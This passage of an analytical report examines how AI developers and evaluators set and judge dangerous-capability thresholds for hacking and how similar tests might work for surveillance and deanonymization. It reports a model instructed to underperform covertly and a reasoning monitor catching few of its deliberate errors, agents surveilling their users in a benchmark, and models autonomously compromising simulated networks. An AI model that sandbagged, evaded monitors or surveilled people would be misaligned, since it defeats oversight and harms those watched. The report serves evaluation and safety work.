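Treating the whole population as a single task 304,000 hours long would not fix the measure. That task would be about 25,000 times as long as AISI's longest, which would wrongly suggest that no current model comes close. Long hacking tasks are hard because their steps depend on each other. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on an 18-minute step, an attack that needs all ten such steps to work succeeds about 11% of the time without retries (0.8¹⁰). But an office that runs the same model on a thousand separate people gets about 800 good profiles, because a failure on one person has no effect on the next. A model with an 18-minute horizon is therefore enough if the office can run many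 copies.

People could do this by hand, however, at least at the prices in *Profiling for Pennies*. If an analyst costs $30 an hour, an 18-minute profile costs about $9, so a million profiles cost about $9 million by hand and at most $3 million with the agent. A wealthy government could afford either. The agent would deliver almost six times as many correct facts, but a budget that covered one million people by machine would still cover about 330,000 by hand. For a single pass over a population, the 2025 model lowered the cost of surveillance that was already possible.

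The change in price is more important. AISI compared the cost of different models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model released five months later that anyone can download, cost $0.28. If profiling became cheaper by the same factor of about 45, a $3 profile would cost about 7 cents. A million of them would cost $67,000, and renewing them every week for a year would cost about $3.5 million, against roughly $470 million for analysts working by hand. The factor may not carry over, since profiling involves a lot of web searching and hacking tasks may not. But such a drop would not show up in a time horizon, because the cheaper model handles tasks of the same length. To detect it, an assessor would have to measure how many people a fixed budget can cover at a stated level of accuracy.

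Expert hours work better as a measure of difficulty for the stalker, who is looking for one person in hiding. That search might take a professional investigator several days, and longer searches are harder.

Uplift is the more direct measure for both actors, but Chen and colleagues did not measure it, because they compared an agent working alone with students working alone. A trial for the stalker's case could follow RAND's design and give untrained volunteers one evening to find consenting targets who have tried to disappear. Half the volunteers would have an agent, and the testers would count both right and wrong names. A trial for the agency would naturally use trained analysts and measure how many people a team of ten can assess in a week without exceeding an agreed error rate. RAND's two results suggest that both trials should test agents as well as chatbots, and that they should be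 repeated when the tools change.

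## Setting the bar and deciding that a model has crossed it

Even when testers know how a model's score compares with people's, someone has to decide which score is high enough to act on. OpenAI calls such a score an indicative or canary threshold and treats it as a warning that a model may have reached a tier. OpenAI's cyber decisions between August 2025 and September 2026 show what sets off the warning and what a developer can conclude from it.

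### A tripled score without a High rating

In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, solved 76%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company still did not rate the new model High in cyber capability.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains why. The model's CTF score was strong but below the bar, so the bar must have been above 76%. The model also fell short on CVE-Bench, which tests how reliably it handles routine flaws. OpenAI reasoned that a tool that makes even occasional mistakes can't support large-scale attacks.

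Part of the jump came from compaction, which lets the model condense its earlier work when it runs out of room and then carry on, so it could try many more approaches before stopping. Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, did not have time to make full use of this feature when it tested the model for OpenAI. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, fewer than the 29 GPT-5 had solved, while OpenAI's tests showed a near tripling. Irregular's figure may be too low, and OpenAI's may reflect persistence more than new skill.

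OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating but asked for harder tests. In December, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.2-Codex, released that month, had the best CTF score yet. The company again decided against High because the model was not consistent enough, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

### What changed in February 2026

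GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It did no better than its predecessor on CTFs, and the largest change was on the cyber range. The table shows every model's score on the 15 range scenarios OpenAI used in February.

| Model | Professional CTF tasks | CVE-Bench | Cyber range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% | Below the bar | 60% | Not High |
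| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Best so far | 87% | 53% | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 80% | Treated as High |

The score rose from 53% to 80% because GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It solved five that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, including three that every earlier model OpenAI ran on them had failed. One required the model to control a machine over an unreliable connection and decide when to wait and when to retry. GPT-5.3-Codex failed one scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved, but the older model had used an unintended route, which OpenAI then closed. The scenarios GPT-5.3-Codex still failed included the hardest ones on evading defences.

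The CVE-Bench change is much less impressive. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% differ by about three successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent and those were the models' true success rates, a rerun would reverse their order about a quarter of the time. Yet GPT-5.2-Codex missed the bar and GPT-5.3-Codex cleared it, so unless OpenAI moved the bar, it must lie between the two scores. A developer that sets a bar so close to its models' scores needs many more attempts, or a rule for results that are too close to call.

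Range scores also depend on which scenarios the range includes. In December, when the range had 11 scenarios, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 82% and GPT-5.2-Codex 73%. OpenAI then added four harder scenarios, and the same models dropped to 60% and 53%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have cleared an 80% bar in December and missed it by 20 points in February. A percentage works as a bar only if the developer also fixes the tasks. OpenAI did score the older models on the new scenarios, which kept the comparison between models fair.

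Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed its cyber bars before it saw the results, because its written account gives no numbers for them. Its biology tests are easier to check. On TroubleshootingBench, a test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures, the bar is 36.4%. That is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs, so about four in five of them scored no higher. OpenAI gave the same figure in November 2025 and September 2026. On a test of virology questions, it used to compare models with a typical expert's 22.1%, but by September 2026 it had adopted a bar of 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, above both figures, so the change didn't affect the outcome.

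### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI calls high scores on all three cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for the High tier. Falling short on any one test therefore rules a model out, but a model that scores high on all three may still not be capable enough to qualify.

If every High model would pass these tests, failing one therefore shows that a model is below High, while passing shows only that it might be High. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for High as a precaution. Anyone who cites the High rating as proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks on well-defended companies is claiming more than OpenAI did.

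GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's long CyScenarioBench scenarios. According to the firm's *Model Evaluation*, it often found a plausible way in, but failed to stay on course over several stages or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular considered the model "materially similar" to the two previous models and described the High rating as conservative.

The two findings are compatible, since OpenAI had claimed only that High was possible. But they show that the verdict depended on which tests OpenAI required. If OpenAI had required CyScenarioBench as a fourth test, GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed it and OpenAI would have ruled High out.

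When a model must pass every test to trigger the safeguards, each added test makes the trigger harder to reach. Suppose a model that really is High passes any one test 95% of the time, and the results are independent. The developer would wrongly clear it about 14% of the time with three tests (1 − 0.95³) and about 23% of the time with five. Requiring only one pass would miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms.

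OpenAI's biology rule is less strict than its cyber rule. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology though it cleared only three of the four tests. It passed one of those three only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% bar.

Ruling out a tier also depends on the test problems being solvable. OpenAI ruled out the High tier in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. That tier requires the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. One piece of evidence was a set of 20 problems that had each held up an OpenAI team for more than a day. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.8%. But when it reviewed the set for GPT-5.6, it found that some of the problems were impossible under the test conditions, so the low score was weaker evidence of inability than it had seemed.

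The model must also be trying to do well for its scores to show what it can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment didn't test whether Astra would underperform without being told to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly, so any decision to rule out a tier because of low scores carries that risk.

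The February precaution looks reasonable in hindsight. In April, Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 might remove some of the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.3-Codex had never done. GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High, but because OpenAI had acted early, the safeguards were already running when the stronger GPT-5.5 arrived.

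### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

For the Critical tier, OpenAI relied more on whether a model could carry out the dangerous task itself. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, several days to look for flaws in real, widely used software, including browsers. Sol found promising leads but never produced a complete working exploit without help, which OpenAI took as evidence against a Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* was consistent with this, since GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found. But OpenAI warned that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

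OpenAI first said that Astra might reach Critical, and then said on September 1 that it believed Astra did. The second statement is much stronger than February's "cannot rule out", and passing a set of necessary tests could not have justified it.

Several of the older tests had stopped being useful. The security vendor MindFort, citing OpenAI's system card, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.7% on the professional CTF tasks, within a year of GPT-5 scoring 27% in August 2025. OpenAI retired that test in September 2026. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the benchmark could no longer measure how far ahead Astra was. OpenAI also suspected that test material had been in the training data.

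The company added newer tests that were harder to contaminate.

| Test | Why Astra was unlikely to know the answers | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of ExploitBench | Its 20 flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended | Ran its own code far more often than Sol, using far fewer tokens | Lower |
| SRE-Bench, on analysing software without its source code | Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately written programs | 99.2% within four tries | 68.7% |
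| Sandbox Bench, on breaking out of or through protective software | The maintainers did not know about all but one of the flaws | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Keeping SRE-Bench private solved the contamination problem, but the test was still too easy, and Astra reached the ceiling the first time OpenAI reported a result on it. Sandbox Bench can still measure improvement, at least until a model finds the other 12 flaws. OpenAI could rebuild the new version of ExploitBench every few months, because researchers keep finding flaws in browsers. Developers should probably plan for every cyber test to become too easy within a year, and have the next one ready before then.

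On the new ExploitBench, Astra also found two zero-days that were not part of the test and used them in its exploits. No score would capture this evidence, which matters because the Critical definition describes finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and the benchmark had asked only for exploits of known ones.

### Experts as judges, and who checks them

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from trials on real software. Its security experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and some standard tools, and Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel. The experts checked safety and confirmed the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Researchers normally tell an AI agent where to look and stop it from wasting time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent.

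Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections that ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of the products while their makers worked on fixes.

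An automated grader might have accepted the browser result after 29 hours, but the experts noticed the missing protections and demanded a harder test, which makes the final evidence much better. However, the experts were OpenAI's own staff, and nobody outside the company can repeat the trials without knowing what Astra attacked.

Irregular provided an outside check with its FrontierCyber tests, in which a model tries to break into current software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

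| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones because the labels are predictions of difficulty, and some were wrong. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, when Irregular first tested it, but 15% of the September set. Astra solved 38% of the September set, about two and a half times Sol's rate on the same challenges. Comparing Astra's result with Sol's original 10% would make the increase look almost fourfold. Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%.

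Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both routes to Critical in OpenAI's definition require hardened targets. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's trials ran for many hours with web access and many copies of the model. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and a browser that OpenAI calls hardened might not qualify.

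Even if OpenAI's trial results are accepted as reported, one browser and one operating system may not amount to the "many" critical systems in the definition, and OpenAI has never said how many it means. The rating was therefore a judgement, but a defensible one, because the trials showed the dangerous ability directly and AISI later found that Astra broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

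Such judgements need checking because a rating can disadvantage the developer, and a company in a commercial race has reasons to find the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Checking also helps when there is no conflict of interest. While preparing its Astra results, OpenAI discovered that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used. It improved the grading and told the benchmark's maintainers.

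### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical levels, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. Google calls the distance between the threshold and the level a safety buffer. The alert may depend on test results, expert assessments or other information.

The buffer is necessary because a developer doesn't test continuously. A model that is safely below the level today may have a successor above it before the next full assessment. The right size depends on how fast models improve and how long the gap between assessments is. Google publishes no formula, but a simple one would be

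alert threshold = level ÷ 2^(gap between tests ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer decides that its cyber level corresponds to a time horizon of 16 hours, and it tests every six months. If horizons double every 8 months, it should set the alert at about 9.5 hours. If they double every 4.7 months, it should set the alert at about 6.6 hours. A developer that assumed the slower rate when the faster one was correct could clear a model at 9.4 hours, then find six months later that its successor had reached almost 23 hours. Google says that it may test more often or adjust its alerts if progress makes the buffer too small.

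OpenAI's canary thresholds and Google's alerts have different consequences. When GPT-5.3-Codex cleared the canary thresholds, OpenAI applied the safeguards for High. When a model reaches one of Google's alerts, Google investigates how close the model is to the level and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, the response may instead include changing the alert threshold.

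That option is sensible if the original alert was badly placed, but it also lets a company move the bar after a model has crossed it. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change would make the option much harder to abuse. An outside expert could also review the reasoning before the new threshold takes effect.

### Ruling out a privacy attack

Suppose a developer had set a simple bar for deanonymization that a model crosses if it can name the owners of at least one in ten pseudonymous accounts, with 90% precision, from several thousand candidates. The attack by Lermen and colleagues would already have crossed it, with 54% recall at that precision in the LinkedIn test, which had a much larger pool of candidates. The attack would have crossed even a bar set a hundred times higher than the older method's recall.

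The attack would have missed the bar on film discussions, where it found only 8.5% of users. Under a rule that requires passing every test, like OpenAI's cyber rule, this one failure would mean the model had not reached the tier. But the film test isn't necessary, because many of those users may have revealed too little for anyone to match them. An attacker doesn't have to succeed on people who reveal almost nothing if others reveal plenty.

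OpenAI's February conclusion about hacking is also the right one for deanonymization. Nobody can rule out that current models are capable of serious deanonymization, although they have not been shown to unmask people who are trying to hide.

A test can rule out the ability only if it is easier than a real attack, because failing a harder test doesn't show that a model would fail at the real thing. OpenAI's cyber range is easier to attack than a real company network because it has no defenders. For deanonymization, testers could give the model a fixed list of candidates that includes the right person, so it doesn't have to search the open internet. They could also choose targets who have taken only one precaution, such as changing their username. A model that can't find those people is unlikely to find someone who has taken five precautions. Today's models would probably pass such a test,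 so it probably wouldn't clear them, but it could show that the ability can't be ruled out.

The testers would also have to show that each case can be solved. A pseudonymous account may contain too little information to identify its owner, so failing on it, like failing one of OpenAI's impossible research problems, would not show that a model lacks the skill. Professional investigators could work on every case without a time limit, and testers would drop the ones that none of them could solve even after a hint. This would remove some cases that only a model could solve, but unsolvable cases would no longer lower the scores.

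Contamination is at least as serious a problem for privacy tests as for hacking tests, because some models can name people from memory, as Wen and Li found. OpenAI dealt with it by using flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and privacy testers could do the same with accounts that consenting volunteers open after that date. Like the new ExploitBench, such a test would need new material every few months, which here means new volunteers. Over time, it would also become more expensive than the hacking test, because software companies disclose new flaws anyway, while volunteers have to write new posts.

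Refusals are harder to handle, because OpenAI's adjustment for biology doesn't work for precision. Testers would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, like the "helpful-only" versions that OpenAI uses for some of its biology tests. Even then, deliberate underperformance would be difficult to spot. Unlike in hacking, where giving up looks like failure, declining to answer is often the right response in deanonymization, so a model that names nobody could be cautious, incapable or underperforming on purpose.

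Finally, the test must be large enough. If the bar is 5% recall, a score of 4% on a small test doesn't show that the model is below the bar, because its true rate could easily be higher. With 300 targets, a developer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5% only if the model found eight or fewer (2.7%). Leaving a buffer like Google's would require an even lower score, but nobody knows how large the buffer should be because nobody has measured how quickly deanonymization is improving.

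If a developer writing a privacy tier today bases the bar on a written description of the harm, current models may already be over it, and the developer would have to begin by putting the safeguards in place. The developer would be tempted instead to look at the published results and set the bar just above them, so that no current model crosses it.

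## Why surveillance has no single success event

Hacking exercises test skills one at a time, but an attack on a company needs dozens of them in the right order. The best tool testers have for this is the cyber range, where a model gets a whole network and a goal and must work out the steps itself. Testers could try something similar for surveillance, with a simulated operation that a model either completes or fails. That would work well for finding one hidden person but badly for watching a whole city.

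### From exercises to ranges

AISI first adapted public CTF tasks, then built its own cyber ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represented defenders who monitor a network. A range could combine several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

Separate tasks also can't show whether a model can combine its skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to do these things in sequence or recover from their own errors. According to a review of 111 studies summarised in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026), AI agents lose track of passwords, open connections and routes as they move from one stage of an attack to the next. A CTF doesn't require a model to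 remember these things, because each task starts fresh.

The table describes three of AISI's ranges.

| Range | Length | Goal | First completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, about 20 hours for a human expert | Take over a company network of about 20 machines | April 2026, by Mythos Preview |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | Attack an industrial control system | May 2026, by a newer version of Mythos Preview |
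| Zero Energy | No planned route, so no fixed number of steps | Gain administrator control of a company's research systems | By GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported December 2026 |

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, just over halfway. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. Published counts for GPT-5.5 range from one to three completions in ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two, and AISI's later post gives three. GPT-5.6 Sol has since done better than either, according to The Decoder.

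When a test chains several steps together, failure at an early step can hide whether a model has the skills for later ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the control system. Because neither model reached the control system, their failures don't show whether they could have attacked it. The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

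Both ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Sperisen and colleagues, whose agent had just solved every challenge in RAND's novice trial, also called for tests with active defenders.

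### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be harder than the earlier ranges. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that designing, building and securing it took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The earlier ranges each had a weak route planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no such route, so a model could get through only by finding something the builders had missed.

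*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task on a network with three separate systems of user accounts, for the corporate, management and research parts of a company. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login to it, and must recover the password hash of the main administrator account for the research systems. A hash is a scrambled version of a password, and on Windows networks an intruder can often log in with the hash alone. AISI told the models to recover the hash and gave them no further guidance.

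| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the model never fails. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage twelve in a row about one time in twenty. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build the test with the time taken to pass it.

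AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy closely matches one of the two routes in OpenAI's definition, in which a model carries out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal.

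How well the target was hardened is debatable. AISI switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored logins, because they ran badly on its virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Software on each machine looked for malicious activity, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what it found. AISI had promised real-time incident response in April, but its hardest range still has no defenders to notice and remove an intruder. A result from Zero Energy can't show whether a model would stay hidden, keep its access or cause damage.

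An error in the range's router also helped the models by letting them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the result as starting from an assumed foothold, and that the next version will separately test attackers who start outside the network and those who start with a foothold. The present result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

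The models had no internet access, which may have held them back, and AISI thinks larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could all improve the results. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

### Chains and profiles

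The uncertainty is about what the result means for a real company, not whether the models solved the range, since they either recovered the right hash or they didn't. Holding the hash is not yet a harm, but it is a good criterion for success because an intruder with administrator access can read, change or lock almost everything on those systems. An intruder who stops one step earlier may have some files and passwords but doesn't control the systems.

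One failed step can end an attack, but a model that profiles one person badly can still profile the next person well, and a model that gets one fact about a person wrong can still get the others right. Suppose an attack has five steps, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, and a single failure ends the attack. The model completes about 3% of its attacks (0.5⁵). Now suppose the model tries to infer five facts about a worker: her neighbourhood, her health, her political views, her closest colleague and whether she is looking for another job. If it has a 50% chance of getting each fact right, it gets 2.5 of them on average and at least one about 97% of the time.

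The difference grows with length. The table compares chains of 5 and 32 steps with a profile of 32 facts.

| Success rate per step or fact | 5-step attack completed | 32-step attack completed | Correct facts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost never | 16 |
| 90% | 59% | 3% | 28.8 |
| 95% | 77% | 19% | 30.4 |
| 99% | 95% | 72% | 31.7 |

As reliability rises from 90% to 99%, the long attack goes from rarely working to usually working, while the profile gains about three facts. This helps explain why hacking ability can seem to arrive suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, so AISI could name the model that crossed the threshold. Profiling has no such moment, because a model that gets half the facts right is already useful to an employer, and each better model is somewhat more useful.

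The calculation exaggerates the contrast between attacks and profiles. Real attackers can retry a failed step or take another route. A profile can also depend on a chain of steps. If a model first has to link an anonymous account to a worker and picks the wrong person, everything it then infers from that account is about somebody else. A profile built from messages that people signed with their own names doesn't need this linking step.

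Errors accumulate as well. A model that states all five facts about the worker gets 2.5 wrong on average, and her employer may not know which. But a mistake about her health doesn't usually make a correct fact about her politics less useful, whereas a mistake midway through an attack can make it fail.

### Nothing to break into

In a cyber range, a model succeeds by gaining access it was not supposed to have. An organisation that watches its own people often has that access from the start. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes SurveilBench, which uses 330 invented workplace scenarios to test whether agents carry out surveillance when told to. After some tuning of the instructions, almost every model reported on its user in more than 75% of cases.

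An employer who installs such an agent on work computers doesn't need to steal a login. Whether the agent may legally read the messages depends on the country and the contract, but the model performs the same task either way. A tester can tell from a log that a model broke into a server, because the server was supposed to keep it out, but a surveillance system's log may contain only a program reading files it has permission to read.

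The main weakness of AISI's ranges is that they have no defenders, which makes them too easy, since a real company has people trying to catch intruders. This would matter much less in a test of an office analysing its own records. The office has nobody to hide from except the people it is watching, who usually can't see what the system does. A stalker is more likely to be blocked or noticed, because social media platforms try to stop automated collection and a person in hiding may notice unusual attention.

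A successful surveillance test also gives no one anything to repair. By contrast, when a model gets through Zero Energy, AISI can correct the router, switch the missing protections back on and run the model again. Real defenders constantly fix flaws too, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month.

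Nothing like that protects a worker whose messages suggest she is likely to join a union. The employer could delete old messages sooner or restrict who may analyse them, and a law could require both. These measures can work, but they depend on the employer or on someone with power over it.

### Every additional person

An employer that reads the messages of one worker in ten, chosen at random, sees about 19% of the conversations between two workers (1 − 0.9²), because it sees a conversation if it watches either person. If it reads half the workers' messages, it sees 75%. The harm therefore reaches people the employer never chose to watch. It also grows with each worker added, and no particular number of workers marks the point where the surveillance has succeeded.

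A success rate leaves out the harm done by wrong matches. A failed intrusion usually leaves the target much as it was, although a clumsy one can crash a system, but a mistaken identification affects a person who may have nothing to do with the activity being monitored. Suppose a government office runs a model over a city of 5 million people every week to find strike organisers, and the model wrongly flags one person in a thousand, or about 5,000 people in the first week. If the errors were random each week, about 250,000 people would be flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.999⁵² is about 5%). A model is more likely to misjudge the same people repeatedly, because their messages contain whatever misled it, so fewer people would be on the list but they would stay on it.

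The office may not regard any of this as failure. If it wants to stop a strike, frightening a few thousand uninvolved people could help, or at least do its plan no harm. In hacking, the attacker's success and the victim's loss are usually the same event, so counting successes comes close to counting harm. But a tester who asked only whether the office got what it wanted would miss everyone it wrongly accused.

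### Campaigns of small attacks

Much of the harm from hacking accumulates too. OpenAI allows for this in its High tier, which emphasizes the scaling up of attacks, and the NCSC's recent reports describe the same pattern.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used known weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but attackers had become faster, more persistent and able to reach more targets at a lower cost. The agency mostly attributes this to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but probably not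 to change what attackers want.

A cyber range would give little warning of the attacks the NCSC described. The Decoder reported that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and no model of that generation had finished the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The NCSC hasn't named the open models behind the attacks, so they may not be GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. But its description suggests that a model too weak to take over a simulated company can still help criminals break into many badly protected real ones.

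Hacking and surveillance can both build up gradually, but they differ in what accumulates. A hacking campaign consists of break-ins, each of which either happened or didn't, and an investigator can often count them afterwards. Surveillance of a city consists of judgements about people, which may be partly right, may change the following week, and may do harm whether right or wrong.

The objection also strengthens the case for measuring cost. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although both solved the range every time. A pass mark would show no difference between the two models, but the lower cost matters a great deal to someone planning a thousand attacks.

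### Naming one person

A dissident who writes under a false name permanently loses its protection when the authorities learn the real one. For that writer, the search either succeeds or fails, as a break-in does. The ten thousand other people the authorities looked at during the search may never notice.

The search can also succeed quite suddenly, even though it works by accumulating facts. Suppose the writer lives in a city of 5 million people, and each clue in the blog fits one resident in 20. If the clues are independent, the number of other residents who still fit falls quickly:

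| Clues | Other residents who fit all of them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 625 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.08 |

After four clues, the authorities have a list of suspects, and after six they have almost certainly identified the writer. A real search would need more clues because real ones overlap. People who work at the port, for example, also tend to live near it. Still, at some point one more correct inference is enough to identify the writer. There is no such point when an employer profiles someone whose name it already knows.

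The cyber method fits this task fairly well because the end result is a name or an address that a program can check, and partial progress is worth much less than completion, as in The Last Ones.

Someone who uses a model to identify a person may find out that the name is wrong only by acting on it. The authorities might demand records from the platform, but a stalker might go to the address, and a wrong name would lead them to an uninvolved person. A test would therefore have to penalise wrong names, whereas a cyber range doesn't need to penalise wrong hashes.

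### Two questions a watcher can ask

These cases divide fairly cleanly by the question the user asks the model. "Who writes this blog?" has one right answer, whoever is asking. The answer to "Which of our workers are likely to strike?" depends on how likely a worker must be to count, which the user decides. A model asked for the 200 people most likely to organise a strike will return 200 names, even in a city where nobody is planning one.

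| | Targeted identification | Population monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who or where is this person? | Which of these people fit a description? |
| End point | The right name or address | None; the user repeats the analysis |
| Value of partial progress | Low until few candidates remain | Roughly in proportion to the people covered |
| Who can suffer from errors | Whoever the model names by mistake | Everyone the model wrongly flags, week after week |
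| Most useful result of a test | Share of cases solved, with wrong names counted | Accuracy, number of people covered and cost |

Whether surveillance has an endpoint doesn't depend on the size of the actor. A state agency hunting for one journalist's source is finished when it identifies the source. A man who already knows where his former partner lives, and has a model summarise her public posts every evening, is monitoring one person as an office might monitor a city. His surveillance has no point of completion, but a test range that ended with finding her address would have counted it as complete on the first day.

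Some operations combine targeted identification with broader monitoring. An office that tries to unmask every anonymous account in a city repeats targeted identification thousands of times. Testers could estimate its success rate per account in something like a cyber range, then multiply by the number of accounts. This would measure the unmasking but miss most of what follows, when the office sorts the identified people by opinion and watches them.

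Testers could still simulate monitoring in an invented town where they decide which residents are organising a strike. They could count the test as passed when the model finds 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags fewer than one resident in a thousand, but they would be choosing those thresholds themselves. A model that found 89% would be almost as dangerous as one that found 90%, whereas an intruder with 89% of an administrator's hash can't log in.

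Regulators often set limits where there is no natural breaking point. They cap the lead in drinking water, for example, though the harm rises gradually. They can do this because they have estimated how much harm each additional amount causes. A threshold for population monitoring would need the same kind of estimate.

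## Estimating harm from benchmark scores

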